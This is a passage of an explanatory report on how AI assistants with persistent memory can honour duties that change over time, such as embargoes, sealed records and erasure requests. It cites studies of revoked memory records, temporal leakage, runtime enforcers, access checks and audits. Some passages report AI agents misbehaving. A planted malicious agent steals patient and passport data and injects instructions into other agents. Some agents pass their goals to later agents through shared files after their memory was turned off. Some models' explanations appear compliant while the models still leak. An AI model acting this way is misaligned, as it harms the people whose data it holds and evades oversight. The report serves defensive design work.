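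- **The system records and shows the revocation but returns the record anyway.** Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it with its filter off.

Even Graphiti detected the revocation in only four of nine scenarios when it was stated in prose. If the hospital forwarded the sealing order to its assistant as an ordinary email, the most likely failure would be that the system never marked the conviction as sealed.

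### A guard for stores that do not filter

Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and any memory system. It first withholds every record that the system shows as revoked. Then it looks for contradictions among the rest. For two texts x and y with sets of meaningful words W(x) and W(y), it calculates the overlap

|W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|).

If this value is at least 0.45, the guard treats the texts as being about the same subject. It then checks for a sign of opposition, such as a pair of antonyms, different amounts of negation, or two sets of numbers with none in common. If it finds one, it withholds the older text, or keeps both and reports the conflict if the dates don't show which is older. An earlier version inferred the order from the search ranking. With one system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy, kept the revoked one, and raised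 the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

Where the store exposed its marks, the guard matched the filter, as expected, because both read the same field. Its main advantage was with mem0 under indirect insertion, where unsafe actions fell to 0 of 810 with the guard, compared with 5 and 24 of 810 with the store filter in the two configurations. With Zep, the guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, and agents still took the unsafe action in 315 of 810 trials, down from 364. It also withheld valid information, including 6 of 24 current facts in one mem0 configuration. With cognee and Graphiti, agents did slightly worse with the guard than with no defence.

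The guard could easily miss a change to item A. Suppose the memory contains "results embargoed until 07:00 on 3 March" and "results embargoed until 07:00 on 17 March". Both texts contain 07:00, so their sets of numbers overlap, and neither contains a negation or an antonym of a word in the other. By the published test they don't conflict, so the guard would let both dates through.

Filtering can also fail once an agent has written its own conclusion into memory. In another experiment on Graphiti, agents that had followed a revoked policy saved their decision as a new record. The filter removed the old policy but left the new record, which had not itself been revoked. When the decision was written straight into the store, 71.6% of the next agents took the unsafe action despite the filter. The figure was 7.5% when Graphiti's normal process selected what to keep, and that process saved few of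 these decisions. The assistant's March ranking of job applicants is a record of this kind.

Adding a reviewing agent that used the same memory helped little. When one agent had acted unsafely, a reviewing agent that asked its own question made the same mistake in 341 of 354 runs. With the filter on every agent's searches, no agent acted unsafely.

### From replaced policies to secrets

The study tests replaced policies rather than secrets, but its findings about the stores carry over well to secrets. A search that ignores the mark on an old policy will also ignore the mark on a sealed conviction, because it compares meanings regardless of what kind of duty the mark represents.

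The 43.1% figure doesn't apply to item B. Agents in the study chose between two contradictory instructions, and the harm came from following the wrong one. Nothing contradicts the conviction in item B, which is still true on 2 June. Only who may use it has changed. A model that finds only the conviction might therefore repeat it more than 43.1% of the time, or less if its training has made it cautious about criminal records. The guard's search for contradictions doesn't help here, because a sealing order doesn't deny that the offence took place.

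The closest match is the postponement of item A, where the same memory holds both an old release date and a new one. An unfiltered store will probably return both, possibly with the old one first.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The instruction to disregard superseded facts gave the agents no way to identify them. Naming a date in the instruction might help. Several groups have tested this for a different purpose. To judge how well models predict events, they ask about past events with known outcomes and tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain day. *ExAnte* (2025) calls the use of later knowledge temporal leakage. It notes that developers can't solve the problem by removing facts from the model, because each question may have a different cut-off.

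In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Every model's training data extended past the outcomes of the older questions but not those of the newer ones. The study measured error as (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gave an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A model that set aside its later knowledge should do equally well on both groups of questions. Without the instruction, the models had much lower error on the older ones. The instruction reduced that gap by 48%.

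The remaining gap could exist because the newer questions were harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about late 2024. The average error was 0.136 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, and 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier. On newer questions about events after both models' training data ended, the two did about equally well.

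Among models trained specially to reason, 98.8% of the written explanations did not refer to anything after the cut-off, but these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. An auditor who read only the explanations would have concluded that nearly all of them complied.

The wording of a date limit also affects how well models follow it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu et al., 2026) compared "Assume today is May 1, 2009" with "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". Both set the same limit, but models revealed later information less often with the second, more explicit wording. They also did so less often when the limit came before the question than after it. Leaks were most common for events just past the cut-off. GPT-5.4 revealed the outcome in 49.6% of cases when the event was one day past the cut-off, and in 7.2% when it was 30 days past.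 Its average leak rate was 22.3%, compared with 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Better prompts help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that stating a cut-off in the prompt has potential but also limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that prompts built around recall worked better than prompts asking for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. The gain was largest when knowledge from after the cut-off was related to the question only through cause and effect.

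Training has achieved more. Ding, Wu and colleagues taught a model to judge whether an answer respects a cut-off and to explain any violation. For Qwen2.5-7B, leakage fell from 76.8% to 0.8% on short questions, but only from 21.8% to 14.0% in longer, encyclopedia-style answers. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) note that the same fact may be proper evidence for one cut-off and a violation for another. Their method samples several answers to each question. If any answer contains a claim from after the cut-off, the training rewards answers only for avoiding such claims, giving exp(−0.5n) to an answer with n of them. If none does, it rewards good predictions. Across three tasks, leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

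These experiments concern knowledge in a model's weights, but the hospital's assistant mostly reads confidential information from a separate memory. The hospital's problem is easier because the application can leave a record out of the prompt. An investigator who replays the disclosure of 2 June should leave out records added after that date, because merely telling the assistant to imagine that it is 2 June would be an unreliable test.

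### Memory stores with dates and expiry filters

Some memory stores can do this directly because they record both when each fact holds in the world and when the system learned of it. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) describes one called Engram. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Engram gives the old fact an end date and links the new fact to it. A filter then selects the facts that applied at the time a question concerns. On LongMemEval, a test of 500 questions about long chat histories, Engram answered 83.6% correctly, compared with 73.2% for the same model with the full history in its prompt. On questions about facts that had changed, Engram scored 87.5%.

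Engram also searches in several ways and adds summaries and passages from the original chats. Wang hasn't yet tested these parts separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the dates. Storing dates isn't enough by itself, since Graphiti also keeps both times and still returned every revoked policy in the direct-insertion test.

Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, build the expiry of facts into the retrieval score:

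score = βσ + log ρ − λΔt + log V + log Ω + log M

Here σ is the similarity between the record and the question, ρ measures how well the record's category suits the question, and Δt is the record's age. V falls once the date of an event has passed, and Ω falls when a newer fact replaces the record. M, which an ordinary similarity score lacks, is 1 if the record's status (active, superseded, expired or retracted) suits the question, and 0 if it doesn't. Since the logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity, a record with the wrong status can't appear in the results, however similar it is.

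The system correctly answered 76.9% of 516 test questions whose answers depend on which facts are current, compared with 61% for mem0 and 70.5% for MemoryOS, the best of the other systems. Mullick and Tüzün designed that test themselves, but their system also beat mem0 on an independent one, by 46.8% to 32.9%. When they swapped the elaborate categories for a few general rules about when facts expire or are replaced, accuracy hardly changed. Basic status information therefore accounts for most of the accuracy gain, which is encouraging for a company that wants something simple. However, the categories did roughly halve the rate at which the model made up answers.

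Both designs need changes before they could enforce the hospital's duties. Their dates describe when a fact is true, and the conviction doesn't stop being true on 1 June. The company would have to store "recruiters may use this conviction" as a separate fact that ends on 1 June, and link the conviction and everything derived from it to that permission. Fortunate Recall can also return expired records in answer to a question about the past. That is sensible for an old address, but a recruiter who asks what the file showed in January should not get the conviction. Engram never deletes a contradicted fact, so the company would need a separate way to erase the remark about medication.

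A filter can act only on changes that somebody has recorded. Suppose managers plan to brief their staff on the results at 09:00 on 3 March, two hours after the release. The board then postpones the release, and someone updates the embargo but nobody cancels the briefing. The briefing entry has no expired date or revocation mark, but following it would now break the embargo.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit invalidation. Its method applies when an agent returns to a team after an absence. One stage looks for events during the absence that might undermine something the agent remembers, and another decides whether each event does. On a test of implicit changes using a Qwen model, TRACE was 52.3% accurate, compared with 30.0% for the best of the simpler methods, but processed about 2.3 times as much text. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem, a method that reconciles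 facts when it stores them, was 80.6% accurate to TRACE's 58.9%, but processed about four times as much text. TRACE gave no consistent benefit when the records stated explicitly what had replaced what.

A model may retrieve new information and still not use it. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a memory system called LightMem failed to adapt to an implicit change in 78.6% of the cases where it had retrieved evidence of that change. So whoever moves item A's release date should also search for plans that depend on the old date, rather than assume the assistant will notice that they are affected.

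### Permissions that nobody withdraws

The rule in force also depends on who currently has permission to see or do what, and research on agents has largely neglected how permissions end. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what entitles a stored record to influence an action. Researchers have developed ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them during use, let them expire with age, or establish afterwards whether a permission was current when the agent relied on it. Permissions that one agent passes to another are a particular gap, because withdrawing the original permission should also withdraw any passed on from it.

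An assistant with persistent memory can keep acting on consent after the setting in which someone gave it has changed. The accountant who moved from finance to recruitment in February could still receive the unpublished results in March if the assistant relied on a January note that the accountant was cleared to see them.

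## Enforcing a timed duty inside an agent

A check outside the model could have caught the accountant's outdated clearance before the results reached the conversation. An application can place such a check at several points between the memory and the outside world. It can also rely on an instruction to the model or keep a record encrypted until the duty ends.

The right control depends partly on how the duty changes. A duty can lapse, begin late, pause or reverse, and a control that only withholds information can't erase that information.

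| Where the company enforces the duty | Changes it can handle | What the company must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | All four on paper, none reliably | The model's understanding and obedience | The model applies an old rule, or hints at the fact |
| Check before memory reaches the prompt | A lapse or a late start; after a pause or reversal it can stop use, but can't keep or erase anything | Labels, users' identities, and the code on every route into the prompt | A label is missing or out of date, or one route skips the check |
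| Check on outgoing acts | All four, if it can order a deletion as well as block one | Complete and timely reports of what the system does and what happens outside it | A revealing sentence passes as a harmless act |
| Encryption | A lapse at a fixed time, or the erasure that follows a reversal | Whoever holds the keys, and the clock | Someone has already read or copied the plaintext |

An instruction is the easiest control to set up and the most flexible, because one sentence can cover a case that no programmer foresaw. But the model has to recognise when the rule applies, then withhold a fact that is in its context. In Shen and colleagues' tests, an instruction was far less effective than a filter on the memory store. Instructions remain useful where nobody can write a precise rule, such as for the tone of a staff newsletter during the embargo.

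### Events an enforcer can control

Runtime enforcement is a technique in which a separate program, the enforcer, follows what a system does and intervenes to keep it within a policy. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, divide events by what the enforcer can do about them:

- It can stop a suppressable event, because the system asks before acting. Disclosing the results would be one.
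- It can order a causable event, such as deleting the remark about medication.
- It can only observe the remaining events, such as a court's sealing order or an employee's request.

The enforcer can intervene when the system requests an action, or respond after an event it couldn't prevent. It can also act unprompted just before each tick of the clock. It needs this last ability to enforce deadlines, because there may be no other event to trigger it on the day an erasure is due.

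An enforcer is sound if the resulting events always comply with the policy. Soundness alone is a low standard for item A, since an enforcer that blocked every answer about the results forever would meet it. A transparent enforcer also does not intervene when the system already complies.

The enforcer must also keep up with the system. If the clock ticks every t seconds, Hublet and colleagues require

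t > δ(system) + 2δ(link) + δ(enforcer),

where each δ is the longest time that part can take, and the link counts twice because messages travel both ways. With 50 milliseconds for the assistant, 20 for the link and 40 for the enforcer, the total is 130 milliseconds, so a tick every second leaves plenty of time. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for one hospital company. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, present a newer enforcer, EnfGuard, that handles up to 1,000 to 10,000 events per second, depending on the policy. EnfGuard can also count events, so the company could limit how many free-form answers the assistant gives about the quarter before the release.

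### Formulas for items A, B and D

These enforcers take policies written in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular people and records and to the time between events. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) gives the logic's operators English names, which make the formulas easier to read.

For item A, let x be any figure in the results and r any recipient:

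ALWAYS FORALL x, r. disclose(x, r) IMPLIES ONCE release(x)

ONCE release(x) is true if the company releases x now or released it at any earlier time. The formula contains no date, so nobody has to edit it when the board moves the release from 3 to 17 March. Because it treats each figure separately, publishing the revenue in February ends the confidentiality duty for the revenue but not for the profit. A working version would also need an exception for staff who prepare the results.

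Item B needs an operator for a state that can begin and end:

ALWAYS FORALL r. disclose(conviction, r) IMPLIES NOT ((NOT unseal(conviction)) SINCE seal(conviction))

P SINCE Q is true if Q happened at some point and P has held at every moment after it. The part inside the outer brackets is true if a court has sealed the record and no court has unsealed it since. It is false in January, so the assistant may disclose the conviction. From 1 June it is true, and the enforcer blocks disclosure. If a court unsealed the record in September, the enforcer would allow disclosure again, and a second sealing order would restore the block. The simpler condition NOT ONCE seal(conviction) would keep the block in place forever, even after an unsealing order.

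The enforcer applies this rule to events in the order they reach it. If notice of the sealing reaches the enforcer only on 4 June, it will already have allowed the disclosure on 2 June.

For item D, Hublet and colleagues offer a formula for the right to erasure, with time in days:

ALWAYS FORALL d. request(d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30] delete(d)

The employee's request on 10 May creates an obligation to delete the remark by 9 June. EnfGuard puts such obligations in a queue, removes one when somebody fulfils it, and otherwise triggers the deletion just before the deadline. Without the 30-day limit, EnfGuard could postpone the deletion forever without breaking the rule.

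Waiting until the last moment is hardly erasure "without undue delay", and it could also miss the deadline. If the memory system needs 30 days to clear its copies, as OpenAI allows for deleted chats, a deletion ordered on 9 June would finish in July. The company should therefore set a much shorter limit for starting the deletion, perhaps a day.

A formula can look right and still get the timing wrong. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić converted 966 formulas from DAPRECO, an existing formal version of the GDPR, and closely examined its rule that a company must be able to demonstrate consent. Legal experts had helped to validate that rule, but it applied only when a person gave consent at the same moment as the company processed the data. Adding ONCE before the consent event fixed the error. The study was preliminary and involved no legal experts of its own, so its evidence that such mistakes occur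 is stronger than its evidence that the corrected formulas capture the law. A sensible precaution for the hospital is to test each formula on invented histories for which the lawyers have already written down the correct outcomes.

### When a hold outlasts the deadline

Suppose the company hasn't yet erased the remark when the employee's lawyer writes on 20 May about a possible discrimination claim over the lost night shifts. The legal department places a hold on the remark, and eventually lifts it on 30 September. Let HELD(d) stand for (NOT lift(d)) SINCE hold(d). The hold then adds this rule:

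ALWAYS FORALL d. delete(d) IMPLIES NOT HELD(d)

The erasure rule requires the company to delete the remark between 10 May and 9 June. The hold forbids deletion from 20 May until the lawyers lift it on 30 September. Deleting the remark between 10 and 19 May would have satisfied both rules, but those days have passed. Because the hold continues past 9 June, the company must break one of the rules, however good its enforcer is.

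WhyEnf, the tool that accompanies the earlier enforcement paper, could not accept this pair of rules. In its model, an event can be causable or suppressable, but not both. The erasure rule needs an enforcer that can cause the deletion, and the hold needs one that can suppress it. Even with a more flexible tool, somebody would have to decide which rule has priority.

Here the hold should come first, because of the GDPR's exception for legal claims. But the hold should postpone the erasure rather than cancel it. Let DUE(d) stand for (NOT delete(d)) SINCE request(d), which is true when someone has requested an erasure and nobody has carried it out. Two rules then replace the original deadline:

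ALWAYS FORALL d. request(d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30] (delete(d) OR HELD(d))

ALWAYS FORALL d. (lift(d) AND DUE(d)) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,7] (delete(d) OR HELD(d))

From 20 May, the hold satisfies the 30-day rule, so the enforcer doesn't order a deletion on 9 June. When the lawyers lift the hold on 30 September, the seven-day rule restores the duty to erase and gives the company until 7 October to comply. Without that rule, a one-day hold could permanently cancel the employee's request. The company would have to justify choosing seven days.

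An enforcer that intervenes only when necessary will now order a deletion only if no hold is in force. The company must still prevent staff and scheduled clean-up jobs from deleting held data, which it can do by treating their attempts as a separate event that the enforcer can suppress. It should also give every hold a case number. Otherwise, if two lawsuits concern the same remark, the remark could be deleted when one ends, even though it is still needed as evidence in the other.

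The employee's request can still have an effect in the meantime. After 10 May, another rule can let only the people handling the request or the claim use the remark, so the assistant stops planning shifts around it.

### Maris and groups of agents

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) applies formulas of this kind to groups of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. Before a message or tool call takes effect, Maris adds it as an event to a copy of the log and checks whether the longer log would break a rule. It can then block the message or call, mask certain fields, or let it through with a warning.

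The tests used three sets of 20 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini running every agent. In one set, agents identified patients at risk of a disease and sent them text messages. Only the agent that sent the messages needed names and phone numbers, but the software showed every message to every agent. Cui and colleagues made one agent malicious, and it obtained patient data in 80% of tasks by reading the other agents' messages, and in 75% when it also planted instructions for them. In a travel-booking set, a malicious hotel agent obtained information meant for the flight agent, such as passport numbers, in every task. Maris cut these rates to 0%, and the agents still completed all the tasks.

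The evidence on time rules is thinner. One rule allowed text messages only within an hour of a patient search, and others required consent from a supplier or traveller. To test them, Cui and colleagues shifted timestamps and added or removed consent events, and Maris blocked every forbidden act. They don't report how often agents broke these rules without Maris, so the tests show only that the checker applied the formulas correctly.

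Maris added 4.87% to the running time on average, ranging from 1.1% in a supply-chain set to 9.3% in travel booking. Each check took about 15 milliseconds in the supply-chain set, which needed 3 checks per query, and about 34 milliseconds in travel booking, which needed 61. Maris passes the entire history to the checker each time it checks a time rule, so checks would probably slow down as an assistant's log grew over a year. EnfGuard suits a long log better because it updates its state as events arrive.

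For the hospital, Maris could enforce the rules for items A and B but not the one for item D, because it can't order a deletion. Its supplier rule also mishandles renewed consent. The rule permits access if the supplier has consented at some point and has never revoked consent, so if a supplier revokes consent in March and renews it in April, access remains blocked. The condition (NOT revoke) SINCE consent would restore access in April.

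The paper's guide to the logic explains SINCE backwards, a small slip that could cause a worse mistake. Suppose the hospital's engineers relied on that guide and wrote seal(conviction) SINCE NOT unseal(conviction) for item B. Under the standard definition of SINCE, this formula is true at every moment when no unsealing order is issued, so the enforcer would have blocked disclosure of the conviction in January, when it was still public.

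Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4o write formulas for two requirements, ten times each. All 20 formulas caught the violations, but one also blocked legitimate work because of missing quotation marks. Anyone who uses a model to draft formulas should therefore test them on permitted acts as well as forbidden ones.

### Why free text is harder

Maris can mask a phone number reliably because its agents write to each other by choosing from a fixed list of acts and filling in named fields, rather than in ordinary prose. The system rejects any message that doesn't fit this format and makes the agent try again. But a free-text field can still carry anything, including a patient's number, and checking that the message template contains text won't detect it.

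The hospital's assistant mostly writes sentences, and the enforcer can't identify the events they represent. If an employee asks about a bonus and the assistant answers "I wouldn't plan around one", that amounts to disclose(profit, employee). Similarly, "about what the new car park cost" gives the size of the profit. Another program, usually a second language model, has to match each sentence to an event.

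The guarantee then covers only the events that this program recognises. Even if it recognised 95% of disclosures, it would probably miss at least one of 20. The company can make a miss less likely by limiting what the assistant may write about a restricted subject. A fixed reply to questions about the results is in effect a structured message.

### Checks before memory reaches the prompt

A model can't paraphrase a record that it never receives. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, therefore places the check between the memory and the prompt, and objects that a filter on the output acts only after the model has read the fact. Each record has an audience, the people present when the system recorded it. If V is the set of people who can see the current conversation and Aud(F) is the audience of record F, the system may put F into the prompt only if

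V ⊆ Aud(F),

which means that every current viewer belongs to the record's audience. When the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public records. A direct lookup of a restricted entry returns the same "not found" as one for an entry that doesn't exist, so the refusal gives nothing away.

No forbidden record entered the prompt in any of Liu's 79 synthetic scenarios. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the design, because the check compares two sets and doesn't depend on a model's judgment. In practice, it is difficult to apply the check on every route into the prompt. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) report an incomplete access check that they found while testing MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them work on. When an agent fetched a record by its identifier, the service checked which customer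 owned the record, but not whether that agent could read it. The operator fixed this during the study.

Liu's rule needs a change before it can enforce a timed duty, because it fixes the audience when the system saves the record. Recruiters who took part in the January conversation would still belong to the conviction's audience after 1 June. The company could make the audience depend on the time t of each request, so that the test becomes V ⊆ Aud(F, t):

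| Item | Audience at first | Audience after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A: results | Staff preparing them | Everyone, from the release |
| B: conviction | Everyone in recruitment | Only people whom the law still lets see it, from 1 June |
| C: complaint file | Staff handling the complaint | The same staff, until the company erases the file |
| D: medication remark | Whoever plans the rota | Only people handling the request or a claim, from 10 May |

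Where no reliable label exists, a language model can judge each record instead. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tried this with MilaMem, a memory system they built. A model read every record a search returned and passed on sensitive details only if the task clearly needed them. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 57.61% to 31.82%, while the share of helpful answers fell from 74.90% to 70.10%. That is a good trade-off for ordinary personal details, but a leak rate of almost a third is far too high for a sealed conviction.

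Goel and colleagues also argue that the memory system, rather than each agent, should govern access. An agent tends to use whatever helps it finish its task, and when many agents share a memory, one careless agent can expose its contents. This applies to the hospital, where finance and recruitment may use separate agents that share a memory.

A record that never reaches the prompt may still be stored. MilaMem carried out 47% of users' requests to forget something, the highest rate of the systems tested. It hides the memory from search but keeps the text in a raw log. For item D, that would be suppression rather than erasure.

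### Labels that follow a fact into its copies

An access check on a record doesn't protect a summary that has lost the record's label. In the operating system design *rgpdOS* (2022), personal data always travel inside a wrapper called a membrane. Only built-in functions can collect, update, copy or delete the data, and they ensure that every copy has its wrapper. *MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models' memory. Its units of memory carry information about their origin, version and permissions, and can expire automatically when a task ends.

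Copying a label is easy when the system copies a whole record. A summary may combine several records with different labels, so the system needs a rule for combining them. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, set out such rules for agents that delegate work to other agents. The agent that receives the work gets only the permissions that every governing policy allows, so delegation can never widen access. For a summary s of records F₁ to Fₙ, the equivalent is

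Aud(s, t) = Aud(F₁, t) ∩ … ∩ Aud(Fₙ, t).

Suppose a summary written in February contains both the unpublished results and the remark about medication. Until the results are released on 3 March, only someone who both prepares the results and plans the rota may read it, and there may be no such person. After the release, everyone who plans the rota may read it. This works only if the summary keeps links to its sources and the system recalculates the audience at each request. With a fixed label from February, the summary would stay too restricted after the release, while a hiring note with a fixed label from January would be too open after 1 June.

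Strict combination can make long summaries almost useless, because each added source can only shrink the audience. If Liu's system can't trace the individual facts in a summary, it shows the summary only to the assistant's owner, but a company assistant has no single owner. Short summaries that draw on one or two sources would suit the hospital better, and they also work better for erasure.

Keeping the links between records and their sources is feasible. Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains in which each record derived from the one before, four steps deep, and MemClaw traced all of them back with the correct author at every step. But links cover only what happens inside the system. If a recruiter reads the hiring note and later tells the assistant about the conviction in their own words, the new record has no link to the old one. The assistant would then have to rely on checking the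 content, with all the problems of free text.

Even with the right rules, software may not apply them every time. Tripathi and colleagues' system intervened on 94.8% of policy violations in their evaluation, while agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. At that intervention rate, the system would miss about one violation in 20, which may be tolerable for a spending limit but not for an embargo.

### Encryption that opens or closes on a date

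Encryption can enforce a duty of confidentiality even against someone who copies the whole memory, as long as they lack the key. *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes two ways to delay access to the key. Trusted agents can hold it until the agreed date, or the sender can encrypt it so that recovering it takes a known amount of computation.

In their puzzle, the sender chooses two large secret primes, multiplies them to get n, and hides the key K as

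C = K + a^(2^t) mod n.

To recover K, a reader must start with a and square it t times in a row. Extra computers hardly help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The sender can use a shortcut because they know the primes. For a delay of 14 days on a machine that does ten million squarings per second, t would be about 12 trillion.

A time-lock puzzle cannot release item A at exactly 07:00. Solving it takes a fixed amount of computation, so when it opens depends on how fast the machine is and when the reader starts. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle meant to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

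More recent systems again rely on trusted agents but divide the trust among many. In tlock, which Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler described in 2023, a network of independent organisations jointly publishes a digital signature at regular intervals. The signature for a given moment also unlocks every message locked until then. Nobody can open a message early unless enough members of the network collude.

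This would give item A a precise release time, but a locked file the company had already handed out would still open on 3 March even though the board had postponed the release. For the hospital, a key held by the people who control the release would be more practical, though it requires trusting them.

Destroying an encryption key makes a readable record unreadable. Boneh and Lipton proposed this for backup tapes in *A Revocable Backup System* (1996). Their system encrypts each file before writing it to tape, so the owner can later revoke the file by destroying its key, without finding the tapes. The US standards agency NIST calls the technique cryptographic erase and includes it in its guidelines on clearing storage media, which it revised in 2025. The technique works only if the encryption is strong, the data were encrypted before they were stored, and every copy of the key is destroyed,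 including any in a backup.

For item D, the company could encrypt the February message with its own key and destroy that key on 10 May, which would make the message unreadable in every backup at once. A single key for the whole memory wouldn't work, because destroying it would make everyone else's records unreadable too. The company would also have to keep the key while a hold applies, since destroying it would destroy evidence just as deletion would.

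Neither technique controls what happens after someone decrypts the record. The line about a health condition in the employee's profile is a separate text, so destroying the February message's key leaves that line readable. The same applies to an embedding computed from the message, a cached prompt, or the email to the staffing agency. The company could encrypt these copies under the same key, but it would still need labels and links to find them. It couldn't do this for the agency's copy.

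Timed release has the same limit. The staff who prepare the results must read them in February. If one of them pastes the profit figure into a chat, the assistant's memory contains it in plain text, even if the company has encrypted the official file. Encryption therefore protects item A best if the company gives the assistant no readable copy before the release. It can do little for item B, because the assistant read it when the record was public.

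### Who may move a date or lift a seal

Nearly all these controls respond to triggers, so anyone who can report a trigger can change the duty. If the assistant accepted chat messages as evidence, an employee could end the embargo by typing that the board had released the results. The enforcer should accept notice of a release only from the system that publishes the results. It must also verify who is making each request. MemClaw discards any identity an agent states and inserts the one tied to the agent's credential.

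The board, or an officer it authorises, can reschedule the release of item A. Only a court can lift the seal on item B, but the company may be stricter than the order requires. The legal department places and lifts the hold on item C, and the surgeon named in the complaint should have no say in it. For item D, the employee makes the request, but someone other than the employee's manager should decide whether an exception applies.

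The company should require more proof when acting on a false report would do irreversible damage. For example, it might let one lawyer place a legal hold but require two to lift it, because lifting a hold by mistake can destroy evidence, while placing one by mistake only delays an erasure. Someone could also impersonate the employee to request an erasure, so the assistant can stop using the remark as soon as the request arrives and delete it once the company has confirmed who sent the request.

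Wrongly delaying a release can be as harmful as releasing too early. If someone falsely postponed a security fix, servers would stay exposed, so a postponement may need as much proof as an early release. The system should also allow quick action in an emergency. A publishing system that waited for the PHP maintainers' signal would have held back Chainguard's early release, and anyone at Chainguard overriding it would have had to do so deliberately and under their own name.

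When a release date changes, the new date must also reach the part of the system that enforces it. Margalit and colleagues found that MemClaw could reject a new record as a near-duplicate before checking it for contradictions. "Results embargoed until 17 March" differs from the old entry by a single number, so a memory system with this flaw might discard the board's new date and keep 3 March. This is another reason to keep release dates in a separate table of duties.

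The engineers who maintain the enforcer can bypass all of this by editing a formula or setting the server's clock forward. The company should require a second person to approve any change to the rules, and take the time from a source that the assistant's administrators can't adjust.

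## Auditing whether timed duties were kept

Even if two people must approve every change to the rules, someone who didn't build the system should later check what it did. This auditor may be a regulator, an outside firm or the company's compliance staff. For each timed duty, they need to find out whether the company recorded the right rule, whether each act complied with the rule in force at the time, and whether the system still holds any information it should have deleted.

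A company can succeed at one of these and fail at another. On 2 June the assistant obeyed the rule in its memory, but that rule was out of date. The company could also record the request about item D correctly and stop the assistant from ever mentioning the medication, but still leave the medication in a summary.

| What the auditor asks | Evidence | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
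| Did the company record the right rule? | Court orders, board decisions and employees' requests, compared with the table of duties | That no order or request got lost before anyone recorded it |
| Did each act comply with the rule then in force? | A log of answers, searches and deletions, and every past version of the rules | That the system logged every act, described it correctly and had the right time |
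| Does anything remain that should be gone? | Searches of each store, links from records to their copies, and test questions | That the company listed every store, and that outside recipients deleted their copies |

An auditor can test some of these assumptions. They should look for lost orders by tracing a sample from the court's records into the company's table, because starting from the table would reveal wrong entries but not missing ones.

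Complete logging is harder to establish. Hublet and colleagues require a system to report every relevant action to its enforcer, and they rely on a technical expert to judge whether it does, because an auditor can't tell from the log alone what is missing. The auditor could ask the assistant 50 questions about a harmless record and check that all 50 appear in the log.

The list of stores also needs to be longer than most companies would make it. Lin and colleagues include logs, indexes, snapshots and controlled copies, and any working summaries, pending plans and cached state that contain the information. They cite an experiment in which researchers turned off the agents' memory tool and some agents then passed their goals to later agents through shared files.

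### Checking a log that is still growing

An audit log often lacks something the auditor needs. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, describe a checker that allows for this by treating each basic statement as true, false or unknown. They distinguish four kinds of gap:

- **The future.** On 20 May, nobody can know whether the company will have erased the remark about medication by 9 June.
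- **Human judgment.** HIPAA lets a hospital give the police health information if it believes that a death was suspicious, but a program can't determine what the hospital believed.
- **Other systems.** The log of disclosures may not show whether the recipient worked in finance or recruitment that day, because another database holds people's roles.
- **Missing history.** If the system failed to log some past moments, nobody can confirm that a condition held throughout.

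The checker takes a log L and a policy φ, decides everything the log can settle, and returns a residual policy ψ that contains only the open conditions:

reduce(L, φ) = ψ.

The checker runs again on ψ when the log grows. Garg and colleagues prove that every run finishes, that any later log satisfies ψ exactly when it satisfies φ, and that ψ contains no basic condition that can already be decided from the log.

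In their example, a hospital's records department must answer a patient's request for information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. A check on day 7 finds no reply, but this isn't yet a violation. The residual policy requires that someone in the department send Alice her record by day 33, and that sending it earlier was not feasible. It also keeps the general rule for anyone else who asks. If a complete log still shows no reply after day 33, the department has broken the rule.

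Similarly, for item D, a program can check whether the company deleted the remark by 9 June, but a person has to decide whether a deletion on 8 June was "without undue delay".

Garg and colleagues estimate how much of this work a program could do for the 84 HIPAA clauses on sending health information. The program could settle every basic condition in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The other 43 depend more heavily on human judgment, so the program would save an auditor a lot of routine work but couldn't replace one.

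Late orders need care in this method because, as a log grows, an unknown statement can become true or false but is then fixed. Suppose the company's software notes "not sealed" on 2 June because no order has arrived. The order that arrives on 4 June then contradicts a status the checker has already treated as settled. The software should instead mark the status for 2 June as unknown until someone has searched the court's records for that day. The checker then leaves the disclosure undecided on 2 and 3 June and marks it as a violation on 4 June.

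### When the rule changes during the check

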